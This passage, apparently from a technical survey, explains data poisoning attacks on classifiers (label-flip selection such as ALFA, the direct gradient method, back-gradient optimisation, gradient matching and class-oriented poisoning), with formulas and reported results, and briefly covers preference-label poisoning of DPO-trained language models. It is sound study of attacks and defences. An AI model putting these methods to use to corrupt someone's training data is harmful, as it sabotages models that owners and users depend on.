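Solving this exactly means retraining the classifier for every possible combination of flips. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried it for 20 flips among 300 points, which gives more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Choosing the flips one at a time with the current classifier doesn't work well either, because each flip can change the classifier and so change how useful the next flip is. If the attacker can flip only one label, neither problem arises, because there is no next flip and the attacker can retrain a small SVM for each of the 300 candidates.

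ALFA replaces the test error with an easier goal. It looks for labels that the original classifier finds badly wrong and the corrupted classifier fits well. To set this up, write every training point down twice, once with its true label and once with the flipped one, and let $q_i$ record whether copy $i$ belongs to the poisoned training set. The problem becomes

$$\min_{q,\,w,\,b}\;\; \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{2n} q_i \left(\ell_i^{\text{new}} - \ell_i^{\text{old}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

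Here $\ell_i^{\text{old}}$ is the hinge loss of copy $i$ under the original classifier, $\ell_i^{\text{new}}$ is its loss under the corrupted one, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the losses relative to the penalty. The set must contain exactly one copy of each point, and the flipped copies must stay within the budget. A classifier with a low loss on the poisoned set and a high loss on the original set should also do badly on test data, which is the attacker's goal.

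Since whole-number choices of $q_i$ would again make the problem intractable, ALFA allows fractions between 0 and 1 and alternates two steps:

1. Keep the classifier fixed and choose the best $q$. The objective and the constraints are linear in $q$, so this is a linear program.
2. Keep $q$ fixed and retrain the SVM on the copies, weighted by $q$. This is a quadratic program, much like ordinary SVM training.

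Neither step can raise the objective, and the procedure usually settles after 5 to 10 rounds. ALFA then flips the labels with the highest $q$ until the budget runs out. For 300 training points, the whole calculation took about three seconds.

ALFA starts with every new loss at zero, so in the first round it picks the flips that raise the old loss most. Flipping a positive point with a score of 3 raises its old loss from 0 to 4, while flipping one with a score of 0.2 raises it only from 0.8 to 1.2. ALFA therefore begins with the points that the original classifier gets right most confidently. In later rounds, it drops a point if the retrained classifier still can't fit its false label.

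### Points near the boundary and points far from it

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with three simpler rules for choosing which labels to flip. One chooses at random. Nearest-first selection flips the labels of the points closest to the decision boundary, where a careless labeller might make mistakes. Furthest-first selection flips those of the points furthest from it, which even a careless labeller would normally get right. In a synthetic test, each rule flipped 20 of 100 training labels. The points lay in a plane, and the true boundary was either a straight line or a parabola. The 800 test points were split evenly between the classes, so guessing would give an error of about 50%.

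| Pattern and SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Linear pattern, RBF kernel | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic pattern, RBF kernel | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

On the linear pattern with an RBF kernel, 20 random flips hardly affected the error, while 20 selected flips multiplied it by ten. Furthest-first selection did more damage than nearest-first in all four cases. An SVM can fit a mislabelled point near the boundary with only a small shift, and it tolerates some errors there anyway, but a mislabelled point deep inside its own class keeps affecting the boundary until the boundary has moved a long way.

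For a single flip, this suggests choosing a picture that the model classifies confidently, but distance from the boundary isn't enough. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) compared seven ways of selecting the flips in a follow-up, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*. They found that furthest-first selection worked rather well against linear SVMs but poorly against SVMs with an RBF kernel. Under that kernel, a remote point resembles few others, so its false label mostly affects its own surroundings. By the first-order rule, the best candidate is a confidently classified picture that also resembles many of the pictures the attacker wants to move, so a clear, typical 5 is probably a better choice than a bizarre one.

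One case in the 2012 results comes close to a single-point attack. On the covtype dataset, with an RBF kernel and 100 training points, ALFA reached 50% error after flipping an average of 1.4% of the labels, or between one and two labels. Random flips reached the same error at only 2.5%, however, so this classifier was evidently fragile even without an attacker choosing the labels. The number of flips ALFA needed also rose much faster than the number of training points, to about 4 with 200 points and about 12 with 300. On the other nine datasets, ALFA needed at least twice as many flips at 100 points, and with a linear kernel it typically had to flip between a sixth and a half of all labels.

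### What the attacker can choose with one label

An attacker who flips one label chooses an input and a wrong label for it. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures and nine wrong labels for each, which gives 540,000 possible poisoned points. In the sole-point setting, testing each point takes one gradient step, so an attacker who knows the weights of a small network could test them all. An attacker who cares about one target input can also mislabel that input itself, if they can get it into the training data.

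To choose the wrong label, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, recommend the wrong class with the highest score for SVMs and suggest the class with the largest training loss for neural networks. The first rule picks the most plausible wrong label, while the second picks the least plausible. The second rule offers little benefit for a picture that the network already classifies confidently, because the gap between the prediction and the label is near its maximum for any wrong label. It makes more sense to choose the class that the attacker wants predictions to move towards.

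The attacker cannot choose the gradient's direction freely. If the owner trains only the last layer of a network, the gradient for class $k$ is the gap's entry for that class times the picture's features, $g_k\, h(x)$. Flipping the label changes $g_k$ but not $h(x)$. If some feature is zero for every available picture, no flipped label can change the weights attached to it in that step. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi illustrate the restriction with nested sets. An attacker who submits gradients directly can pick any vector, one who submits data can produce only gradients that some input and label would give, and one who flips labels can use only the inputs already in the dataset.

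It also matters whether the false label comes with a new copy of the picture or replaces the true label of an existing one. Take a two-class logistic model that gives a positive example $x$ a probability $p$ of being positive. Adding a copy with a negative label adds $p\,x$ to the total gradient. Relabelling the original also removes its old gradient, $(p-1)\,x$, so the total changes by

$$p\,x - (p-1)\,x = x$$

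Relabelling an example and adding a copy with the flipped label are almost equally strong attacks when the model classifies the example confidently, with $p = 0.99$. At the decision boundary, where $p = 0.5$, relabelling shifts the gradient twice as much.

The result does not depend on the probability, so relabelling shifts the gradient by the same amount whatever the model's current weights. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved the corresponding result for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one. (This is a different Yang from the one who studied the mislabelled 5.) They proved that, in a simplified model whose scores are linear in fixed features, reversing one preference shifts the gradient by a vector that depends only on the difference between the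 two answers' features.

This gives a test for whether one flip could possibly be enough. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss there. Training settles at those weights only if the flips cancel $g^\dagger$. If $B$ is the length of the largest shift that any single flip can produce and the attacker tolerates a remaining gradient of length $\varepsilon$, then no single flip can work when

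$$\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \varepsilon > B$$

The loss in this analysis is a sum over all comparisons, so for a given target, $g^\dagger$ will usually grow with the dataset while $B$ does not. On a large dataset, one flip can therefore only reach weights very close to those the clean data would have produced. In experiments on real preference data, Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 7 of 50 labels or 10 of 401, and chose targets they knew this many flips could reach. Attackers who can flip more labels have more options, because different sets of flips can have the same effect. Kusaka and colleagues use this to replace an existing set of flips with a smaller one, which works best when the dataset is much larger than the number of features. For attacks on a single prediction, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows how to compute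 the smallest number of flips that would change it.

### Choosing flips by their gradients

ALFA selects its flips once, before training. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi let the attacker, who knows the current weights, choose again in every training round. The attacker controls a fraction $k$ of each batch and may flip a fraction $b$ of the labels in that part, so at most $\rho = kb$ of the batch carries a false label. For example, an attacker who controls a quarter of the batch and flips a fifth of those labels corrupts 5% of the batch. The attacker can't alter the inputs or add new ones.

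The aim is to make the poisoned gradient point as far as possible away from the honest one. For softmax regression, a linear classifier with one list of weights per class, this has a simple solution. Let $\Delta_c$ be the honest gradient for the weights of class $c$. An honest training step would change the score of class $c$ on input $x$ by $-\eta\, \Delta_c \cdot x$, so the class with the largest $\Delta_c \cdot x$ is the one whose score the step would lower most. The attacker gives $x$ that class, $c^*$, as its false label. The benefit over the true label $y$ is

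$$\Gamma = (\Delta_{c^*} - \Delta_y) \cdot x$$

The attacker computes $\Gamma$ for every example under their control and flips the labels of those with the largest positive values, up to the budget. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that if the owner averages the gradients, no other choice within the budget does better on this objective in a given round. Repeating this choice every round may not be the best plan for the whole training run.

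The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with budgets from 5% to 45% and training for 200 epochs in batches of 64. Flipping 5% of the labels, about three per batch, was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. The selected flips generally did more harm than the same number of random ones, and they also worked on a small two-layer network, for which the proof does not hold. Some owners combine gradients from many workers with a median or a trimmed mean, to limit the influence of any one worker. Against these methods, the flips did almost as much damage as an attack that submits invented gradients.

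For a fixed share of flipped labels, the attack often did more damage when the attacker had more examples to choose from. In a test on two MNIST digits, raising $k$ helped the attacker more than raising $b$. An attacker who can flip only one label should also benefit from a larger pool, because it is more likely to contain a very harmful candidate.

The experiments go well beyond single-instance poisoning: with a 5% budget, the attacker flips about 3,000 labels in an epoch of MNIST and can choose different ones in every round. The selection rule would work with a budget of one, but it is less useful against a model that has finished training, because the honest gradient is then close to zero and there is little progress to reverse. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also describe a version that steers the model towards weights chosen in advance, which would suit a trained model better.

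### Flipped labels and ordinary label noise

Real datasets contain many wrong labels, and models usually cope with them, so one could object that a flipped label only adds a little noise. Lu, Kamath and Yu provide good evidence for this view. They added mislabelled pictures amounting to 3% of the MNIST training set, without selecting them to cause harm. Accuracy fell by 1.52 percentage points for logistic regression, but by only 0.05 for a three-layer network and 0.01 for a convolutional one. Even when they added as many mislabelled pictures as there were clean ones, neither network lost more than 0.1 points.

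But choosing which labels to flip makes a large difference. Random flips of positive and negative examples tend to push the decision boundary in opposite directions. We can quantify the difference using *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). If each of $K$ flips shifts the gradient by a vector of length $B$, the total shift has length $\sqrt{K}\,B$ when the vectors are perpendicular and $K B$ when they all point the same way. A hundred perpendicular flips therefore shift the gradient only as much as ten aligned ones. This is why defences against random noise can fail against an attacker. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested ALFA on an SVM designed to withstand noisy labels. The SVM resisted random flips, but selected flips still harmed it badly. Yang, Xu and Lai observe that existing robust methods for language-model training mainly address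 random noise or shifts in the data, and they propose what they believe is the first defence of this kind against strategic flips.

Lu, Kamath and Yu relabelled digits by a fixed rule, so their errors were systematic and had no particular reason to cancel. The errors still did almost no harm to the networks, because at 3% the correctly labelled pictures outnumbered them. Consistent errors have much effect only if the mislabelled examples are well chosen or carry enough weight in the training data.

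A single flipped label has no other flips to cancel or reinforce it, so its effect depends on how strongly the clean data counteract it. In the added-point setting they usually do so strongly, and one accidental error in 60,000 labels should have almost no effect. In the sole-point setting there are no clean data to counteract it, and the damage depends heavily on the model and the step size. The unoptimised 5 labelled 6 seriously damaged Yang and colleagues' digit network in one update, whereas Zhao and Lao's flipped label, used with a low learning rate, raised the error on CIFAR-10 by only about 8 points, even after 50 epochs.

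## The direct gradient method

The flipped-label attack leaves the picture unchanged. The direct gradient method (DGM) also starts from a mislabelled picture, but then changes it in small steps, each in the direction that makes the updated model worse on clean data. A wrong label on a confidently classified picture already brings the gap between the model's prediction and the label close to its maximum, so most of any further harm has to come from changing the picture.

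### The forerunner: moving a point uphill

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) developed the idea for SVMs in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Their attacker copies a random training point of one class, flips the copy's label and adds it to the training set. The attacker then retrains the SVM, computes the direction to move the added point that would raise the hinge loss on a separate clean validation set, and moves it a small fixed distance in that direction. The attacker repeats these steps, starting with retraining, until the validation loss barely changes. This is the added-point setting because the SVM trains on all the data every time.

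The hard part is predicting how the trained SVM will change when the point moves. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that the weights of a trained linear SVM are a weighted sum of its training points, $w = \sum_i a_i y_i x_i$, where each $a_i$ lies between zero and a maximum that the owner sets. A point that is correctly classified and outside the margin has $a_i = 0$, so deleting it wouldn't change the SVM. A point exactly on the margin, where $y_i f(x_i) = 1$, normally has a value in between, and a point inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary has the maximum. These facts, together with $\sum_i a_i y_i = 0$, are the optimality conditions, which hold only for a fully trained SVM.

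Suppose the poisoned point $x_c$ moves slightly and the owner retrains fully. The points on the margin have to stay on the margin, which gives one equation for each of them, and these equations determine how the $a_i$ and the bias $b$ change. Let $S$ be the set of points on the margin and $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j\, x_i \cdot x_j$. If a prime marks the rate of change as one coordinate of the poisoned point moves, the equations are

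$$\sum_{j\in S} Q_{ij}\, a_j' + y_i\, b' = -\,a_c\, Q_{ic}' \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j\in S} y_j\, a_j' = 0$$

where the first holds for every point $i$ in $S$ and the second keeps the sum of the $a_i y_i$ at zero.

The factor $a_c$ is the poisoned point's own weight. If the point ends up beyond the margin on its false label's side, $a_c$ and the gradient drop to zero and the attack stalls, so the attacker shouldn't start from a point that almost fits its false label. The equations hold only until a point joins or leaves the margin, so the attacker takes many tiny steps.

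In a two-dimensional test with 25 training points per class, Biggio and colleagues compared the poisoned point's path with the error at every possible position. With an RBF kernel, the point reached the position with the highest error in the area. With a linear kernel, it ended up in a corner of the box they drew around the data. The attack needs a bound like this because the loss of a linear SVM can rise without limit as the poisoned point moves away.

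They then trained linear SVMs to tell 7s from 1s, 9s from 8s, or 4s from 0s, using 100 training pictures for each pair. In their example runs, one poisoned point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, considerably more than the mislabelled picture did before they optimised it. Optimisation made the pictures look more like the digits they were falsely labelled as. The foot of a 7 labelled 1 straightened, and the lower part of a 9 labelled 8 grew rounder.

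These numbers are striking for one point, but they come from illustrative runs. When Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment on random training sets with varying numbers of poisoned points, the error varied a lot, which they attributed to the small samples. One point in 101 is also about 1% of the training data, which would be about 600 pictures in the full MNIST set.

### Yang and colleagues' loop

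*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) explains why the SVM method does not carry over to neural networks. The method requires a model trained very precisely to its optimum, and owners rarely train networks that far. It also requires the attacker to invert the Hessian, which for $p$ weights takes memory proportional to $p^2$ and time proportional to $p^3$. The digit reader that Yang and colleagues attacked had only 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs, but with roughly 50,000 weights, its Hessian would have had about 2.5 billion entries.

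Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing full retraining with a single update on the poisoned point. Their method then goes as follows:

1. Train the network on clean data and save its weights $w^{(o)}$.
2. Take an ordinary training picture $x_p$ as the seed image, such as a 5, and give it a wrong label, such as 6.
3. Update the saved network on this one point, which gives the weights $w^{(p)}$.
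4. Measure the total loss $L_c$ of the updated network on a group of clean pictures.
5. For each pixel $k$ in turn, add a small amount $\Delta$ to that pixel only, update on the nudged picture instead, and measure the clean loss again. The slope for the pixel is the change in clean loss divided by $\Delta$.
6. Move every pixel by the same fixed amount, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative.
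7. Go back to step 3 with the new picture, and stop when the clean loss changes by less than a set threshold.

Step 5 as printed trains the already poisoned network on the nudged picture. The two losses would then differ by an extra training step as well as by the nudge, so the slope would be a poor measure of the nudge's effect. The version above starts from the saved weights each time, which matches the paper's derivation and is presumably the intended procedure.

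Yang and colleagues write $\alpha$ for two unrelated quantities, the learning rate in step 3 and the pixel step in step 6. The owner sets the learning rate, and the attacker sets the pixel step, which determines how fast the picture changes. Below, $\alpha$ is only the learning rate and $\beta$ is the pixel step. Yang and colleagues suggest 0.1 for $\beta$ but give no value for the learning rate, which is a serious omission for a single-point attack.

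### The derivative behind the nudges

The nudges estimate a derivative that the attacker could in principle write down. The poisoned picture affects the clean loss only through the updated weights $w^{(p)}$, which equal $w^{(o)}$ minus $\alpha$ times the gradient of $L_p$, the loss on the poisoned point. Since $w^{(o)}$ does not depend on the picture, changing the picture changes the updated weights by

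$$\frac{\partial w^{(p)}}{\partial x_p} = -\alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial w\, \partial x_p}$$

and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial x_p} = -\alpha \left(\frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial w\, \partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L_c(w^{(p)})$$

The term in brackets is the mixed second derivative, which has one entry for each pair of a weight and a pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the training gradient for that weight changes as the pixel gets brighter. For the digit reader, there are about 40 million entries. Yang and colleagues considered the mixed derivative too difficult to obtain from a formula or by backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradients, so they estimated the end result pixel by pixel.

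For the earlier logistic model with weights $(2, 0)$, suppose the poisoned point is $(1, 1)$ with a negative label, and the clean set is the single input $(0.5, 1)$, which is truly positive. At a learning rate of 1, one update on the poisoned point raises the clean loss from 0.313 to 0.867. The attacker then increases each coordinate in turn by 0.01 and repeats the update. The loss rises by a further 0.0044 for the first coordinate and 0.0051 for the second, so the slopes are about 0.44 and 0.51. Both are positive, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the point moves to $(1.1, 1.1)$. Updating on this new point gives a clean loss of 0.965.

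The exact formula for this model shows where the extra harm comes from. Write $x_c$ for the clean input, $p$ for the probability of the positive class that the original model gives the poisoned point, and $q$ for the probability of the positive class that the updated model gives the clean input. Then

$$\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial x_p} = \alpha (1-q)\Big[\, p\, x_c + p(1-p)\,(x_c \cdot x_p)\, w \,\Big]$$

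The first term in the brackets moves the poisoned point towards the clean input, which makes the two more similar. The second moves it deeper into its true class, which widens the gap between the model's prediction and the false label. Here the brackets contain $(0.440, 0.881) + (0.315, 0)$, so the gain in similarity accounts for most of the slope. The second term fades as $p$ approaches 1, because the gap is then close to its maximum.

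If nothing limits the coordinates, the attack can go on indefinitely. The clean loss is already 2.08 at $(2, 2)$. The listing by Yang and colleagues doesn't keep pixels within their normal range, but an attacker who has to submit a real image file must do so.

### The original results

On MNIST, one update on the optimised image cut accuracy from 96.82% to 8.84%, slightly worse than guessing. The mislabelled seed image cut it to about 70%. On CIFAR-10, LeNet, a small convolutional network, fell from 71.20% to 20.51%. The 8.84% and 20.51% figures are the lowest accuracies the attack reached, both in the sole-point setting. The method did much less damage in a later comparison in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*.

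Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of starting point, an ordinary picture with a wrong label and random noise with an arbitrary one. When the attack started from an ordinary 5 labelled 6, the clean loss rose and accuracy fell much faster than when it started from noise. The first-order rule probably explains the difference. Real digits share many features, so a training step on one also changes the network's output on others, whereas the attack must first give noise features that matter to the network.

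The final images are harder to explain. The 5 labelled 6 still looked like a 5, as one might expect if the attack widens the gap between an image and its label. But the noise labelled 6 became a blurry 6, although Yang and colleagues had expected something very unlike the label. They suggest that the most harmful pattern has a similar structure to the normal one but very different features. That fits the SVM attack, where a 7 labelled 1 came to resemble a 1, but two images are weak evidence for a general rule.

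### Group size, cost and the generative variant

The attacker estimates the harm on a limited group of clean pictures. With a group of ten, a change to the poisoned picture may look useful only because it happens to worsen the results on those ten. A larger group represents the dataset better, and Yang and colleagues found that it made the accuracy curves more stable, but each measurement takes more computation.

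Each round of the method needs one extra update per pixel value, and after each update the attacker has to run the whole group through the network. A round takes 784 extra updates for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With a group of 1,000, one round on CIFAR-10 takes more than three million loss calculations. Producing one poisoned CIFAR-10 picture took almost an hour on a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 150,000 extra updates per round, on a much larger network.

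Yang and colleagues avoid the nudges by using a second network to produce the poisoned picture. This generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. In each round, the generator turns the current picture into a new poisoned one, and the target network takes a single update on it, however many pixels the picture has. The attacker then measures the clean loss and its gradient. They reward the generator if the loss rose since the previous round and penalise it if the loss fell, using the gradient to work out the details of the correction.

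The method is a heuristic, though. Yang and colleagues' formulation takes the gradient that guides the generator with respect to the clean pictures, so it describes how to make those pictures harder for the network, but the attacker needs to know how to change the poisoned picture.

| Dataset | Group size | DGM: lowest accuracy | DGM: seconds per point | Generator: lowest accuracy | Generator: seconds per point |
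|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 9.67% | 4.2 | 16.41% | 3.8 |
| MNIST | 100 | 9.64% | 36.2 | 17.03% | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 8.84% | 345.9 | 16.59% | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20.81% | 259.6 | 23.40% | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20.91% | 580.7 | 20.88% | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 20.51% | 3,447.8 | 20.74% | 14.4 |

Yang and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 239 times, the ratio in the last row. But with a group of 10, the direct method did almost the same damage to the CIFAR-10 network in about four minutes. Compared with that run, the generator was closer to 20 times faster. On MNIST with a group of 10, the generator saved almost no time and did clearly less damage. The times also cover only producing each point, not training the generator, which the attacker has to do beforehand.

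In their measurements, a higher clean loss did not always mean lower accuracy. With a group of 1,000 on CIFAR-10, the generator raised the average clean loss to 7.34 and the direct method raised it only to 4.37, yet both left the network with nearly the same accuracy. Once the network misclassifies a picture, making it more confident in its mistake raises the loss without adding an error. An attacker who tries to maximize the loss can therefore spend much of the effort on pictures the network already gets wrong.

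### Getting all the slopes at once

Automatic differentiation makes the nudges unnecessary. It records the elementary operations in a calculation and works backwards through them with the chain rule. If the calculation has a single output, this gives the slopes for all inputs in a small multiple of the time the calculation itself takes. One update followed by a clean-loss measurement has a single output, the loss, whether the picture has 784 pixels or 150,000.

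The attacker never needs the whole table of mixed derivatives, only its product with one list of numbers, the clean-loss gradient $z = \nabla_w L_c(w^{(p)})$. Muñoz-González and colleagues obtain such products from two ordinary gradients with respect to the picture:

$$\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial w\, \partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} z \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_x L_p(x_p,\, w + hz) - \nabla_x L_p(x_p,\, w)}{h}$$

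where $h$ is a small number. In the logistic example with $h = 0.01$, this gives slopes of 0.438 and 0.510 after multiplication by $-\alpha$, in agreement with the nudges. For a CIFAR-10 picture, two gradients replace 3,072 separate updates. This removes most of the reason for having a generator when the owner takes only one step.

### Back-gradient optimisation

Muñoz-González and colleagues tackled the harder problem of finding the slopes for a network that trains for many steps on a dataset in which the poisoned point is one example among many. Backpropagation through the whole training run would give these slopes, but it would require storing every intermediate set of weights. Their method, back-gradient optimisation, instead reconstructs those weights as it works backwards through the run.

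Suppose training takes $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and ends at the weights $w_T$. The attacker starts with $v = \nabla_w L_c(w_T)$, which describes how the clean loss depends on the final weights, and with a list of pixel slopes $d$ that are all zero. For every training step, from the last to the first, the attacker then computes

$$d \leftarrow d - \eta\, M_t^\top v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta\, H_t v$$

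where $M_t$ is the mixed derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights and the poisoned picture, and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss, both at the weights before that step. The first formula adds that step's contribution to the pixel slopes. The second carries $v$ one step further back in time. At the end, $d$ holds the slope for every pixel, and the attacker moves the picture and trains again.

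With a single step and no clean data in the training loss, this is the derivative that DGM uses. With more steps, the derivative also includes the Hessian, which captures how the other training data counteract the effect of the poison. If the loss has a curvature of 0.1 in some direction and the learning rate is 1, each later step shrinks the effect of an earlier one by 10%, so an effect introduced 22 steps before the end retains less than a tenth of its strength. When training settles near an optimum, the contributions add up to the inverse Hessian, as in the influence function. Back-gradient optimisation therefore covers the training lengths between the single step of DGM and the converged training assumed by the influence function.

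Running training backwards is inexact, because to undo a step the attacker has to add back the gradient at the earlier weights, which are what they are trying to find. Muñoz-González and colleagues use the gradient at the later weights instead. In the logistic example with a learning rate of 0.1, this takes the weights back to $(1.998, -0.002)$, almost exactly the original $(2, 0)$, but at a learning rate of 1 it gives $(1.679, -0.321)$. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, count plain gradient descent among the algorithms that cannot be reversed, and warn of rounding problems in those that can.

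The attack worked well on small models with little data. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained spam filters on 100 emails each. When poisoned points made up 15% of the training data, the error rose to as much as 30% for linear classifiers and 25% for a network with ten hidden units. The error of a logistic digit classifier trained on 1,000 images almost doubled with less than 6% of the data poisoned.

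In their only test on a larger network, they added ten poisoned pictures to 1,000 training pictures of 1s, 5s and 6s, and attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights. The error rose slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, ten poisoned points raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, whereas ten random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. If ten optimised points in a thousand hardly affect a network, one point is unlikely to do better. Poisoned points made for the logistic model had no effect on the network, which matters for attackers who have to guess the architecture.

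Later work gives some support to the idea that poor gradients caused that failure. Engstrom and colleagues compute exact gradients through complete training runs by saving a few intermediate states and rerunning the training between them. A run of 4,096 steps would take about seven times as many training steps, but would need memory for a few dozen states instead of thousands. They found that the exact gradients of standard training were often infinite or useless, because tiny changes in the data had erratic effects on the final model. They had to make the training smoother first, for instance by replacing one type of pooling layer and scaling down the network's output.

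The attack follows the same pattern as DGM. It measures the clean loss, computes the slope for every pixel, moves each pixel by a fixed amount according to the slope's sign, and keeps the result within the valid range. Engstrom and colleagues altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in this way and cut accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack, under the same limits on pixel values, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they trained a standard network without the smoothing on the poisoned data, accuracy still fell by about 10 points.

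Better gradients make poison much stronger, even against networks trained from scratch with plenty of clean data. But 1,000 altered pictures caused about 1,400 additional errors on 10,000 test pictures, or about 1.4 per altered picture. This result is no evidence that one altered picture could make such a network fail.

### Choosing the gradient first

All these methods search for a picture and find out afterwards what it does to the weights. In Bouaziz and colleagues' method, the attacker instead starts each training step by deciding which gradient would do the most harm, then looks for pictures that would produce it.

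The search uses gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research. In some systems, many participants train a shared model by sending in gradients while keeping their data private. An eavesdropper can try to reconstruct a participant's picture by searching for one that gives the same gradient. That search always has a solution, since a real picture produced the gradient, but an attacker's made-up gradient may not correspond to any picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 adjustable numbers, whereas the convolutional network in these experiments had 1.6 million weights, so most possible gradients don't correspond to any picture.

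*Witches' Brew*, by Geiping and colleagues, had already built poison by matching the direction of a malicious gradient, for attacks on a particular test image. Bouaziz and colleagues use the idea to ruin a model's accuracy in general. Their attacker cannot see the owner's current batch, so they estimate the clean gradient $g_a$ from similar data of their own. They then adjust the poisoned pictures to bring their average gradient $g_p$ as close as possible to one of three goals:

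| Goal | What the attacker minimises |
|---|---|
| Make the batch's combined gradient $g_{\text{mix}}$ point against the clean one | $\cos(g_{\text{mix}}, g_a)$ |
| Make it perpendicular to the clean one, so that training stalls | $\cos(g_{\text{mix}}, g_a)^2$ |
| Shift the clean gradient by $z$ standard deviations $\sigma$ in every weight | $\lVert g_p - g_a + z\sigma \rVert^2$ |

The first goal is close to what DGM does implicitly. By the first-order rule, a small update on a poisoned point raises the clean loss by about $-\alpha\, \nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_p$, so the best poisoned picture has a large gradient that points in the opposite direction to the clean one. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes such opposed gradients as the expected signature of indiscriminate attacks in general. DGM, however, measures the clean gradient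 after the update, so it still has a direction to follow when the network has finished training and its original clean gradient is close to zero.

The effect of clean data is also easy to calculate from gradients. In a batch with 99 clean pictures, one poisoned picture can reverse the step only if its gradient points the opposite way and is more than 99 times as long as the average of the clean gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues found that at 1% contamination, attacks with the first two goals slowed training slightly at most. Attacks with the third goal caused the breakdowns under plain gradient descent described earlier.

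They also tested how much weaker the attack becomes when the attacker must submit pictures instead of gradients. Attackers who could send arbitrary gradients reduced the network to guessing at 1% contamination, whether the owner used plain gradient descent or Adam, a popular algorithm that rescales each step. When attackers had to submit pictures, no attack on the convolutional network succeeded if the owner used Adam. At 1% contamination, the network's best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to about 66.3%, and at 20% it stayed above 61%, although training took longer. Stricter limits on the pictures also weakened the attack, which was least effective when each picture had to stay very close to a real one.

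Bouaziz and colleagues present their result as the first poisoning attack to reduce a neural network to chance level. Yang and colleagues had already done this to a digit classifier in 2017, but in an update that contained no clean data. The newer attack works when most of the data is clean, but it needs new poison at every step. In the final version of their paper, from December 2025, Bouaziz and colleagues call this threat model impractical for now and leave open how much damage an attacker could do with fewer chances to intervene.

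## Pushing predictions towards a chosen class

An attacker who uses the direct gradient method (DGM) wants a model to be wrong as often as possible, with any wrong answers, but other attackers want one particular wrong answer. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Class-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, give the example of a recommendation system that suggests the same brand whatever the customer is looking for. In the final version of the paper, *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, they call their method the class-oriented error-generic attack (COEG) and compare it with the flipped-label attack (FL) and DGM in the sole-point setting.

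### Measuring the shift

Accuracy doesn't show where the wrong predictions went, so Zhao and Lao introduce the change-to-target (CTT) rate. Let $N_k$ be the number of test pictures in class $k$. The model assigns $b_k$ of them to the chosen class before the attack and $a_k$ after it. Over all classes except the chosen class $s$,

$$\text{CTT} = \frac{\sum_{k\neq s} (a_k - b_k)}{\sum_{k\neq s} N_k}$$

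Suppose a test set has 100 pictures of each digit and the chosen class is "4". Before the attack, the model classifies 18 of the 900 other digits as 4s. Afterwards, it classifies 558 of them as 4s, so the CTT rate is $(558-18)/900$, or 60%. The rate would have been 98% if the attack had made the model answer "4" every time, and 8% if it had made the model guess at random.

The CTT rate also sets a minimum for the error rate. The model misclassifies all 558 pictures, so its error rate on the 1,000 test pictures is at least 55.8%.

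### How COEG alters the picture

The attacker picks a seed image from any class other than the chosen one. Write $f_o$ for the score of the seed's true class and $f_s$ for the score of the chosen class. COEG changes the pixels to lower

$$\lambda f_s(x) - f_o(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the chosen class's score counts (1 in the experiments). The procedure is short:

1. Compute the gradient of this quantity with respect to the pixels.
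2. Move every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ against the sign of its gradient, and clip the result to the valid range: $x \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x(\lambda f_s - f_o)\big)$.
3. Repeat, but stop if the chosen class's score rises, the true class's score falls, or the number of rounds reaches a limit.
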